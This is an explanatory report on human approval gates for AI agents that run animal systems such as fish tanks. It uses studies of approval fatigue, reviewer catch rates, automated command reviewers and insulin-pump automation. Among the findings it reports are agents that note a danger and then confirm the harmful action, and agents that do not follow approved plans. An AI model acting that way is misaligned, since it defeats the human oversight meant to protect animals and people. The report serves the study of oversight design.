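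*Too much gas can also kill fish.* When water holds more dissolved gas than it normally would at that pressure, bubbles can form in a fish's blood and tissues. *Tolerance to total dissolved gas supersaturation in Atlantic salmon, brown trout* (Isaksen, Pulg and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on 1,440 fish at gas levels from 100% (normal) to 120%. At 120%, half of each group of young salmon and brown trout were dead or dying within 4 to 15 hours, compared with 25 hours for rainbow trout. At 115–120%, bubbles appeared in the gills or under the skin of the larger young salmon and trout within one to six hours.

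Lower levels can also be harmful. In *Establishment of a fish model to study gas-bubble lesions*, goldfish developed severe gas bubble disease after 18 hours at 108–109%.

Over-aerating an aquarium with an ordinary air stone can cause gas bubble disease but rarely does (WikiVet, *Ornamental Fish Q&A 22*). Faulty pumps are a greater concern. A small hole on the suction side of a pump draws in air whenever the pump runs (IRTA, *Gas supersaturation in Aquaculture*), and the pressure in pipes and pumps can then force this air into the water (Alaska Department of Fish and Game, *Gas bubble disease*).

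The agent should not wait for approval before starting emergency aeration. In a dense tank, lack of oxygen can kill within half an hour, whereas excess dissolved gas usually takes hours, so the keeper has time to check for leaks and bubbles. If nobody has checked after an hour, the agent should call again or call somebody else. It should not switch the aerator off automatically, because the original fault may still be there.

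*Restarting equipment can harm animals too.* In July 2006, a power failure hit six buildings on Ohio State University's medical campus. In one of them, 598 mice, 90 rats and a rabbit died, according to the university's *Power loss results in deaths of rodents used in research*. That statement describes a loss of air conditioning, but a university official said the heat came on in some areas when power returned, and one room reached 105 °F (41 °C), according to Associated Press' *Animals killed at OSU after power outage*.

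The Scientist's *Hundreds of OSU research animals die* reports that it was barely above 80 °F (27 °C) outside, which makes it likely that heating contributed. It also reports that a new power-outage alarm had failed.

"Restart everything" would therefore be a bad standing permission for an agent in such a building. "Restart the ventilation, and heat only rooms below 70 °F" would be much safer. An action is protective if it moves the animals' conditions back towards the normal range, so turning on a heater can protect them in January but overheat them in July.

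*Withholding a drug can be as harmful as giving it.* Suppose an agent proposes treating a tank for a fast-spreading infection, and there is a 10% chance that the treatment is wrong and would do 60 units of harm. With a catch rate of 0.5, the gate prevents 3 units of harm. If an overnight delay does 2 units of harm and refusing a needed treatment does 40, the right side is 0.9 × (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 40) + 0.05, or about 5.3. The gate does more harm than good, mainly because the keeper sometimes refuses a treatment the fish need.

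An alternative to removing the gate is to change what happens after a rejection, which for drugs matters as much as the reviewer's judgement. If every rejection led to a call to a vet the same morning, the loss from refusing a needed treatment might be only 5 units. The right side would then fall to about 2.1, making the gate worthwhile.

### What the formula leaves out

Nobody knows p precisely, and the agent's own estimate is unreliable. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer through its screen on tasks where confirming an action could harm somebody. In 81–87% of its harmful runs at the default setting, the model DeepSeek-1017 wrote down the conflict and then confirmed the action. In one example, an agent noted that an MRI scan was dangerous for a patient with a pacemaker. When models ran without written reasoning, they failed to mention the relevant fact in 98.8% of harmful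 runs. Which proposals go to a person should therefore depend on fixed rules, not on the agent's reported confidence.

Past performance is not much help in deciding whether rare, dangerous actions need a gate. The gate on the large dose is worthwhile if at least about 0.4% of proposals are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is lower than that, a keeper would need about 790 correct proposals in a row. At one large dose a week, that would take 15 years, and the agent's model would change many times before then.

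Whether an action is wrong is partly subjective. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and classify 125 actions by coding agents. The pragmatic reviewer judged 87 actions safe, and the cautious one judged 45 safe. Human reviewers may agree more or less often, but two keepers could reasonably disagree about whether to treat a mildly sick fish.

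The formula also depends on how much the keeper values the animals. Suppose one keeper values the fish a hundred times less than another, and so divides H, L and R by 100. For the large dose, the left side falls to 0.025, but the right side falls only to about 0.051 because the term for the keeper's attention stays the same. The gate no longer seems worthwhile, though a bad dose would hurt the fish just as much. A farm or a zoo should therefore not set H by the animals' replacement cost. The answer for the aerator does not change, because gating it harms the fish however much the keeper values them.

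Counting only deaths also makes H too low. The Merck manual lists lethargy, irritation, excess mucus and inflamed gills as signs of chronic chlorine exposure. A dose that injured every fish but killed none would score zero, so no gate would be worthwhile. If the keeper counts each injured fish as a fifth of a death, H becomes 20 and the gate prevents 0.5 units of harm, well above the 0.18 it causes. Choosing a fifth is as much a moral judgement as a technical one, and the fraction should also reflect how long the injury lasts.

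Finally, the formula treats each request separately, but a reviewer who gets many requests may check each one less carefully. Turan simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 requests and then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%. When the software sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. When it sent only the riskiest 64%, 42% got through. Turan assumed this fatigue in the simulation, so the result is not evidence of how quickly real people tire.

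If real reviewers do tire, a routine request takes a few seconds to answer and also makes them more likely to miss a later error. Suppose it lowers the catch rate for the next large dose by two percentage points. With p at 0.05 and H at 100, that adds 0.05 × 0.02 × 100 = 0.1 units of expected harm, twice the direct burden on the reviewer's attention.

An agent can avoid some requests by checking the facts itself first. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can keep searching for an answer or ask a person, whose reply costs money and takes time. For a single task, the best policy is to search until a set number of attempts have failed and then ask. Another attempt is worthwhile if its cost is less than its chance of success multiplied by the cost of asking and waiting.

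Suppose a new alkalinity test takes ten minutes and the keeper usually takes an hour to reply. If only time matters, the agent should run the test before asking the keeper when the test has more than a one in six chance of settling the question. During an oxygen emergency, the agent should start the aerator before checking the probe.

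## Do people catch a wrong action when asked to approve it?

People often fail to catch a wrong action. The calculation for the large dose assumed that the keeper rejects half of the agent's wrong proposals, but when Anthropic showed 1,053 people a dangerous command, only about one in seven rejected it. Nobody appears to have measured how often keepers catch wrong doses or setpoints when asked to approve them, so the evidence comes mainly from people who review code and office tasks, and from farmers who get alerts about their cows.

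### One dangerous command

Anthropic wanted to know whether its coding agent, Claude Code, is safer when users approve each command or when a second AI model checks the commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

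The testers rejected the dangerous command 143 times, a catch rate of 13.6%. The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It missed only six that the testers rejected. Adding the testers' rejections to the automated reviewer's would have brought the total to 943, raising the catch rate by just over half a percentage point.

With this many testers, chance could shift the human figure by only about two percentage points either way, but the artificial setting could have shifted it much further. The testers were not working on their own code, so any who thought the test environment was disposable had little reason to protect it. Fish keepers have more reason to read a request that affects their own fish. But a wrong dose is usually harder to recognize than the commands in the study, which were clearly dangerous.

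Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It published the study to explain why automated review was becoming the default in Claude Code, and it reports that business users who adopted the feature ship about 25% more code changes. The study's results don't include how often the testers or the automated reviewer rejected safe commands, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and a tank of fish is more like those systems than like a coding exercise.

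Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because an AI model graded the harm.

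A catch rate of 13.6% would still justify the gate on the large dose. In the formula, the harm prevented falls from 2.5 units to 0.68, but the downside of asking is only about 0.18. However, the gate would let through 86 of every 100 wrong doses, so a keeper could not rely on it as the tank's main protection.

### Approval fatigue

*Approval fatigue* is the decline in a person's scrutiny as they receive more requests to approve routine actions. In Anthropic's study, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. At a 5% catch rate, the gate on the large dose would prevent 0.25 units of harm, barely more than it causes.

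Testers who click through prompts quickly reach the fiftieth one sooner, so the people who saw the dangerous command late may have been less careful from the start, which could explain some of that drop. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random.

Claude Code users approve 97% of requests for single actions. Most of the commands are probably safe, so users' settings are better evidence of their care than this rate alone. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. In all, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A keeper who tires of approving 30 mL doses could do the same, and the 188 mL dose would then go through without a request for approval.

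*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of code changes that AI agents proposed to open-source projects. Each of the 400 reviewers had reviewed at least ten such changes. They approved 27.9% of changes in the earliest tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the latest tenth, while their comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

General leniency doesn't explain the rise. In the same projects, approval of changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. The agents' changes did not get smaller either. But companies updated their agents during the period, and Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality, so the reviewers may have been right to approve more of the agents' changes.

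Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut their comments most. Improvements in the code could also explain that pattern, since a reviewer who finds fewer faults has less to comment on. Approval rates rose for 52% of reviewers, fell for 28%, and did not change for the rest.

A keeper could face the same ambiguity. After a month of correct 30 mL doses, the keeper can reasonably check the next one less closely. The danger is that the keeper also checks an unusual dose less closely, even though the routine doses are almost no evidence of whether the agent handles a faulty test correctly.

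The median time between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Yu and colleagues think a growing backlog is the most likely reason. A code change can usually wait that long, but a dose approved 13 hours late is based on outdated water readings.

### When more requests make a system less safe

If reviewers get less careful with each request, asking them to review more actions can let more dangerous ones through. In Turan's simulation of a tiring reviewer, 83 of the 125 actions were risky enough to need approval or blocking. A simulated reviewer who starts to tire after 25 requests is 60% reliable by the 45th and 20% reliable by the 65th. Dangerous actions run without review if too few are sent, but sending too many exhausts the reviewer. The safest amount of review is in between and depends on the reviewer's capacity.

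| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve, so a farm can't use the simulation to work out how many requests are too many. The simulation also starts with a perfect reviewer, whereas Anthropic's testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early in a session. The simulation does show that a gate can make too many requests as well as too few, if each request makes the reviewer less reliable.

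Whether this matters on a farm depends on how serious the routine errors are. Suppose an agent proposes 10 large doses and 50 small feeding changes during one shift. Suppose also that 5% of the doses are wrong and would do 100 units of harm each, while 1% of the feeding changes are wrong and would do 1 unit each. If the keeper reviews only the large doses and catches 17% of the wrong ones, she prevents 8.5 units of harm on average. If she reviews all 60 requests and her catch rate averages 11%, she prevents about 5.6 units, which is a third less harm for six times as many reviews.

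If a wrong feeding change is as dangerous as a wrong dose, reviewing everything is better than reviewing only the large doses, because it prevents 11 units of harm instead of 8.5. These estimates use catch rates from Anthropic's coding study, and a keeper who answers 60 requests over a week instead of a shift might not tire at all.

### Mistakes that look right

The dose at ten past two is hard to catch because nothing in the request looks wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find mistakes of this kind in code. Each of 36 participants used an AI agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it had an error that made an automatic check fail, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the remaining two, it had an error that the check did not detect. Participants had been warned in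 the instructions that passing the check did not guarantee correct code.

Participants readily noticed the errors that made the check fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden ones (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a hidden error, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A keeper's confidence in a dose may therefore be poor evidence that the dose is safe.

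People who found the hidden error spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. This doesn't prove that spending longer helps, since fixing an error also takes time. But participants who found only one of the two hidden errors tended to say they had checked more thoroughly on the task where they found it.

People who knew the programming language better fixed more of the hidden errors. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and participants rated their own skill. If the pattern carries over, the best person to review a dose is someone who knows fish and water chemistry, even if they have never used an agent.

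Expertise only partly protects against error when the reviewer sees the machine's answer first. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Working alone, the very experienced radiologists would probably have avoided most of the errors they made when the suggestion was wrong.

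People may check more carefully after seeing an obvious failure, but perhaps only briefly. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors when the task came straight after one with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small and some tasks were much harder than others, though the difference remained after adjusting for difficulty. If keepers react the same way, an overdose on Monday might make them read Tuesday's request carefully but have little effect by Friday.

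The effect of feedback might last longer. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, though practice could explain some of the increase. A programmer can learn within minutes that an error got through, but a keeper who approves a harmful dose may not see sick fish until weeks later, or may never connect them with the dose.

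### Showing the effect of an action

When an approval prompt shows only a command, the reviewer has to work out its consequences. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of coding agents that damaged, lost or exposed files, or could have. They note that an approval prompt shows the command but not which files it will read or change. "Run pump 2 for 47 minutes" likewise omits what the dose will do to the water.

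Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether more information improves decisions. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and, several steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look right, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file can see the problem. The weekly copper doses described earlier are similar, because each dose is acceptable on its own but the fifth brings the total to a lethal level.

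Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions using one of four displays, with 20 people per display. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's instructions and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
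| The same facts, linked to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Linking those facts may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for unsafe requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the linked display than with the plain log (95% interval, 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). When a violation depended on a chain of earlier steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

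The linked display took about twice as long as the short description, but the extra 17 seconds hardly matter if the keeper first has to wake up. The extra rejections matter more. Suppose the study's rates applied to the fast-spreading infection considered earlier, where a wrong treatment would do 60 units of harm and refusing a needed one would do 40. The linked display would prevent about 4.6 units of harm instead of 2.7, but it would also raise the harm from asking from about 4.7 units to 6.7, mostly because the keeper would refuse more treatments that the fish need. Overall, the linked display would make this gate slightly worse, unless a rejection led quickly to a second opinion.

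Real keepers would also see far fewer bad requests. When half of all requests are bad, people have good reason to be suspicious. If only 10 in 1,000 are wrong, a reviewer with the rejection rates from the linked display would stop seven or eight of them and refuse about 140 correct proposals. Keepers would probably soon start approving more of everything, so the catch rate in daily use could be well below the 76% in the study. Hossain and colleagues also used unpaid volunteers, did not register their analysis in advance, and describe the results as exploratory.

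A summary of consequences can be wrong. In a separate test, the software that tracked the agent's steps detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven, and reported insufficient evidence for the other six. When the agent controls a tank, "unknown" can be the most useful result on the screen, because the keeper then knows what to test.

### Fewer prompts, weaker protection

In Yan's study of 113 people without a software background, standing rules reduced the number of prompts but weakened protection. These rules settle routine cases in advance, which might reduce fatigue.

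Seven of the 18 actions in the simulated day, such as reading recent bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned task. One group was asked to review every action. A second group saw only the ten actions that an automated reviewer had forwarded, which included all seven unrequested ones. The third group first set its "allow", "ask" or "never" rules.

| Group | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions blocked |
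|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| Saw what an automated reviewer passed on | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Set standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The main reason was that people mostly chose "ask" and then said yes. When a prompt for an unrequested action appeared, the standing-rules group approved it 66.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% in the group asked to approve every action. Part of this gap could be because people inclined to refuse had already chosen "never" and so saw no prompt. But even counting everything that "never" rules blocked, the standing-rules group stopped 39.6% of unrequested actions, 20 percentage points less than the other group.

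Yan's study can't explain why people with rules approved more. They may have felt that the rules already protected them, since they rated their control over the agent about as highly as the other groups did. The rules group was also not fully randomized, because Yan later recruited extra people for it alone. Some participants may also have wanted the lounge pass, whereas nobody wants a tenfold overdose. The rules didn't clearly save time either, because the difference was too small to be reliable once the time spent setting them was included.

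Cutting requests by 40% did not make people more careful with the rest, which complicates the case for sending fewer. An 18-action day may be too short for much fatigue to develop, so the study doesn't rule out a benefit over months. But it suggests that a keeper needs better requests as well as fewer.

The study also suggests using "never" rules more often. Every action in it that touched private information was unrequested, so a "never" rule would have blocked them all without interfering with the task. Of the 35 people with rules, 10 chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". In an animal system, if the agent has no good reason to silence an oxygen alarm, the builder should forbid it, because asking the keeper each time creates a chance that they will approve it by mistake.

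People seem more willing to object to a plan than to a single action, as the rejection rates for Claude Code suggested. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that their supervision included planning with the agent and setting limits beforehand, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

Approving a plan helps only if the agent follows it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that developers sometimes treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do. A keeper who approves the night's plan at 10 p.m. cannot assume the agent will follow it, so software outside the agent has to enforce the plan.

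### What a keeper's gate could borrow

None of these studies involved animals, so any advice for keepers is an inference from software and medicine. The dose at ten past two shows what the advice would change. The agent's original request gave the pH and the target, and both looked fine. A better one might read:

An approval request to add buffer and raise the pH from 7.0 to 8.0 could show that ammonia has not been tested for six days. It could also explain that if total ammonia is 1 mg/L, toxic ammonia would rise from 0.006 to 0.057 mg/L, enough to damage fish tissue, and recommend testing ammonia before deciding.

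This request states the predicted effect on the fish and makes the missing test obvious, so the keeper doesn't have to remember how pH affects ammonia at 26 °C. But this only works if the builder knew about the connection, and a request with a wrong prediction could be more persuasive than one with no prediction.

*The keeper should take an independent reading before seeing the agent's answer.* The experiment with radiologists suggests that a wrong suggestion can lead even an expert to make a wrong judgement. If the keeper has to enter an ammonia reading before the phone shows the proposed dose, they are less likely to interpret a doubtful colour on the test strip to fit the agent's answer. The test takes several minutes, so it suits a large dose that can wait, but not an urgent change to an aerator. The gate should also show how old each reading is, because a reading that was correct on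 Sunday may be wrong by Friday.

The number of requests also matters, but no study gives a safe limit for keepers. If a keeper gets 50 requests in one sitting, the evidence on fatigue is a good reason to redesign the system rather than ask the keeper to concentrate harder.

The reviewer should know the species and the system. On a large farm, the person awake at night may be a security guard, who can confirm that a pump is running but probably can't judge a dose. It would be better to send the dose request to the fish specialist in the morning and give the guard a short list of emergency actions that need no expert judgement.

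That specialist also needs to stay in practice. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise automation lose the skills they need to supervise it because they no longer do the work themselves. They base this argument on earlier research and report no new experiment. If they are right, a keeper who has let an agent manage the water for two years will judge its proposals less well than on the first day, even without fatigue. Testing the water by hand once a week would maintain the skill and also check the probes.

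A farm could measure its own catch rate by occasionally sending a deliberately wrong proposal with the pump disconnected. Ten such tests would give only a rough answer. Catching eight of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, though catching only one would be a clear warning. The tests should look like real requests and arrive at the same times, because a keeper will do better in an expected drill on Monday morning than at two in the morning. Each drill takes some of the keeper's attention. The keeper should learn the result straight away so that the drill also serves as practice.

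### Would keepers who can see their animals do better?

A keeper can check the tank or barn in person, which should help them catch a wrong action, whereas a coder sees only text. The closest evidence from farms, however, suggests that keepers often don't look, and that they can miss a lot when they do.

*On-farm use of disease alerts generated by precision dairy technology* (2020) reports a year-long study of 1,171 cows on four farms in Kentucky. Sensors on each cow's leg and neck measured how much it moved, lay down and ate. If any of these fell by at least 30% from the cow's recent average, the farmer got an alert. The system sent 24,012 alerts, about 16 a day per farm.

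The farmers believed 55% of the alerts and doubted 8%, but they went to look at the cow for only 21%. On individual farms, that figure ranged from 2% to 45%. Over time, the farmers became more likely to ignore alerts completely. They were more likely to check the cow during the working week and on days with 20 or fewer alerts.

Ignoring alerts resembles approval fatigue, but a farmer who gets an alert has to find out what is wrong, while one who gets an approval request is given a proposed action to approve. The study also doesn't show how many of the ignored cows were ill. Some farmers may have sensibly ignored a brief drop in lying time because they had learned that it rarely means much. The figure of 20 a day comes from comparing busy and quiet days, and can't be used as a safe number of approvals.

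Farm staff can miss illness even when they look for it. *Comparison of physiological markers, behavior monitoring, and clinical illness scoring* cites a combined analysis of seven studies in which people checked beef cattle for respiratory disease by scoring signs such as drooping ears, fast breathing and lack of appetite. They identified only 27% of the sick animals and correctly cleared 92% of the healthy ones. An earlier analysis of two of the studies estimated these figures at 62% and 63%. The 27% estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 12% to 65% according to *Modelling the effects of antimicrobial metaphylaxis and pen size*.

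Because the two problems multiply, a keeper who checks one alert in five and recognizes a quarter of the sick animals would confirm only one case in twenty. Farmers probably do better, because they choose the most worrying alerts to check. Fish may be harder to judge than cattle, since many share a tank and a keeper may not see each one every day.

Looking at the animals also works much better for some decisions than for others. At Brookfield, the rays were behaving strangely at about the time the oxygen alarm went off, so a person beside the tank could have seen that something was wrong. But at ten past two, the fish might look normal, because almost all of the ammonia is still in its less toxic form. The dose would create the danger, so watching the fish beforehand wouldn't reveal it, and a healthy-looking tank could even persuade the keeper to approve.

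For a proposed dose, a second measurement is therefore more useful than a glance. All nine German dairy farms described in *Performance of a Sensor-Based Health Monitoring System* used at least one further method to confirm sensor alerts for mastitis, an infection of the udder. Six used a simple chemical test of the milk, and only one reported relying on visual inspection. These farms had agreed to take part in a study of the sensors, so they may be more careful than most. The milk test is also quick and cheap, which probably made the habit easier to keep up.

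It is still unclear whether people who work with animals would overrule an AI system that recommends the wrong action. A commentary on *Comparison of radiological interpretation made by veterinary radiologists*, which concerns AI software that reads X-rays of dogs and cats, raises the question of whether veterinarians over-rely on such advice or override it when they should. A useful experiment would give keepers a realistic mixture of right and wrong proposals, let only some of them see the animals and test the water, and compare how often each group catches wrong proposals and rejects right ones. The pumps could be disconnected throughout so that no animal is put at risk.

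## What do insulin pumps and other medical dosing machines show about confirmation?

Insulin pumps and anaesthesia machines tend to keep patients closer to target when nobody has to confirm each small adjustment. Patients still decide doses that depend on something the sensor can't measure. In hospitals, a fixed limit stops very large mistakes more reliably than a request to confirm.

Insulin pumps and other medical dosing machines are the closest tested comparison to an agent that doses a tank. They put a substance into a living body based on imperfect sensor readings, nobody can take the dose back, and researchers have tested versions with more and less human confirmation on real patients. But most of these machines run conventional control programs, not language models, and each program adjusts only one or a few drugs.

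### Who decides which dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin leaves glucose high, which mostly does damage over years. Too much can make a person confused or unconscious within hours. Low glucose that lasts two to four hours may cause a seizure, according to *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes*.

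An insulin pump gives a small background dose around the clock and larger doses, called boluses, to cover meals and bring down high glucose. In a *hybrid closed loop*, a program automatically adjusts the background dose using readings from a glucose sensor. The system is a hybrid because the user still has to program a dose for each meal, as *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems* explains. The first on the market, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, came out in 2016. A newer model, the 780G, also gives correction doses automatically, according to *The Advanced Diabetes Technologies for Reduction of the Frequency of Hypoglycemia*.

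| Dose | MiniMed 670G | MiniMed 780G |
|---|---|---|
| Background insulin | The pump adjusts it | The pump adjusts it |
| Correction of high glucose | The user starts it | The pump can give one every five minutes |
| Meals | The user enters the meal | The user enters the meal |

The meal dose stayed with the user for good reason. A pump can't detect that its user is about to eat, and by the time the sensor shows glucose rising, insulin is already late. The user has information that the device lacks, as did the keeper who tested for ammonia before the dose at ten past two. With a correction dose, the user mostly sees the same glucose reading that the program uses, so confirmation adds much less.

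### Removing one decision

The FLAIR trial, reported in *A Comparison of Two Hybrid Closed-Loop Systems in Adolescents and Young Adults* (Bergenstal, Nimri and colleagues, 2021), compared the 670G with the newer system. It recruited 113 people aged 14 to 29 at seven clinics in the United States, Germany, Israel and Slovenia. Each person was to use each system for 12 weeks, in random order.

| | Before the trial | User starts corrections | Pump also gives corrections |
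|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime spent above 180 mg/dL (high) | 42% | 37% | 34% |
| Whole day spent below 54 mg/dL (very low) | 0.46% | 0.50% | 0.46% |

Daytime here means the 18 hours from 6 a.m. to midnight, so the newer system reduced people's time with high glucose by about 32 minutes a day. Time in the target range also rose, according to *New closed-loop insulin systems*.

Automatic corrections could cause dangerously low blood glucose. Bergenstal and colleagues aimed to rule out an increase of two percentage points in time below 54 mg/dL. That was a loose standard, because two points is 29 minutes a day and participants had spent less than seven minutes a day that low before the trial. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.11 to 0.02 points lower with the newer system, which excludes even a small increase.

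One person had an episode of severely low blood sugar while using the newer system, and nobody did while using the 670G. The investigators judged the episode unrelated to the treatment. According to a conference report on MDedge, it happened after the person manually took extra insulin.

One event is weak evidence. With 113 people using each system for 12 weeks, the trial covered about 26 person-years per system. Even zero severe lows in that time would be compatible with a rate of one per person every nine years. A trial of this size can measure everyday control well, but it can't show whether automatic dosing slightly raises or lowers the risk of a rare disaster, which is the main concern for a tank.

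The missing confirmation also can't take all the credit for the better glucose levels. Bergenstal and colleagues used the same pump and sensor throughout and changed only the software, but the software changed in several ways at once:

- The newer system offered a choice of two glucose targets, 100 and 120 mg/dL.
- It had a new control program.
- It dropped out of automatic mode less often.
- It could detect a probable meal and correct more aggressively.

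Any of these could have reduced high glucose. *Feasibility Study of a Hybrid Closed-Loop System with Automated Insulin Correction Boluses* (Nimri, Grosman and colleagues, 2021) tested a version at home in which automatic corrections were optional. Researchers could run a cleaner experiment by switching only that option on and off.

The 670G also differs from an approval gate because its user has to notice high glucose and start a correction, whereas a gate sends the keeper a finished proposal. Some of the benefit in FLAIR may therefore come from doses that users would have approved but didn't think to start. MDedge reports that the automatic corrections made up for missed meal doses, which fits this explanation. Prompts asking users to approve a correction might have recovered some of those doses too, though nobody could answer one every five minutes.

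### Demands that make people give up

The older system often prompted users to calibrate it and dropped out of automatic mode, and users gave both as reasons for abandoning it. According to NIDDK, the US government's diabetes institute, many people stopped using the 670G, especially adolescents and young adults. A person who stops using the system loses its protection along with its alerts, much like the Claude Code users who switched off permission checks.

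The newer system sent fewer alerts in FLAIR. MDedge also describes a separate 90-day study of the system, in which participants spent 95% of the time in automatic mode. Their time in range rose from 69% to 75%, and nobody had a severe low. That study had no comparison group, and its participants were already experienced pump users, who may have been unusually willing to persevere.

A two-year-old may not be able to say that she feels faint, so very young children are in some ways a closer comparison to animals than the people in FLAIR. The LENNY trial, described in *Efficacy and safety of automated insulin delivery in children aged 2–6 years*, enrolled children at 12 hospitals in Finland, Italy, Slovenia and the United Kingdom. Each child was to spend 12 weeks in automatic mode and 12 weeks in manual mode. The pump could stop insulin before a predicted low in both modes, so the trial mainly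 tested whether it could safely add insulin by itself. The investigators concluded that automatic mode was safe and effective.

That is encouraging for patients who can't report their own symptoms. But a small child with diabetes usually has a parent nearby who knows what she has eaten and notices when she is unusually quiet, while fish are rarely watched that closely.

### When the patient doesn't answer

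Some insulin pumps act when the patient doesn't respond to an alarm. In *low-glucose suspend*, the first commercial use of closed-loop insulin delivery, the pump sounds an alarm when the sensor detects low glucose. If the patient doesn't acknowledge it, the pump stops delivering insulin for up to two hours. The patient may be asleep or already unconscious, so an approval gate would fail when the patient most needed help.

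The pump then restarts at its programmed rate, as *Severe Hypoglycemia* describes. Going without insulin for long enough is dangerous too. The spare aerator, by contrast, should stay on until a keeper agrees to switch it off, because extra air rarely does much harm. The pump that adds dechlorinator to a tank's incoming water is more like the insulin pump.

Later pumps act before glucose is low. If a patient sets the low limit on the MiniMed 640G to 60 mg/dL, the pump stops insulin when glucose is below 130 and is predicted to fall to 80 within 30 minutes. Waiting for an alarm at 60 would lose that half hour. Prediction would also help with dissolved oxygen, because a steep fall from 9 mg/L is a better reason to start an aerator than a slow drift at 7.

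Researchers have tested automatic suspension fairly thoroughly. *Utility and precision evidence of technology in the treatment of type 1 diabetes*, a systematic review, found 11 studies, ten of them randomized trials, with 1,130 participants in all. According to *Severe Hypoglycemia*, suspension reduces time spent with low blood glucose, particularly at night, as well as moderate and severe episodes of hypoglycemia. Device makers funded five of the trials and gave equipment or other help to three more, which is a reason for some caution.

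The main objection to automatic suspension is that the sensor may wrongly read low, causing the pump to withhold insulin from a person who needs it. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* reports that temporary suspensions have so far caused only mild rises in glucose and very small rises in ketones, the acids that build up when the body lacks insulin. A mistaken suspension therefore does much less harm than failing to respond to low glucose, so the rule for weighing delay against error leads to the same conclusion here as it did for the aerator.

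A small hospital study suggests how often an approval gate would need a human response. Pinsker, Bartee and colleagues (2021), in *Predictive Low-Glucose Suspend Necessitates Less Carbohydrate Supplementation to Rescue Hypoglycemia*, monitored ten adults for 20 hours. Their pumps suspended insulin 59 times, or about once every three and a half hours per person. The researchers had raised background insulin overnight to trigger suspensions, so ordinary users would probably see fewer. Even so, having to approve each one would disrupt a person's sleep.

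Patients took carbohydrate to treat or prevent low blood glucose in only seven of the 59 suspensions. The median amount was 9 g, well below the 15 to 20 g that guidelines recommend, and nobody needed a second dose. The guidelines don't account for a pump that has already suspended insulin, so a patient who follows them may end up with high blood glucose.

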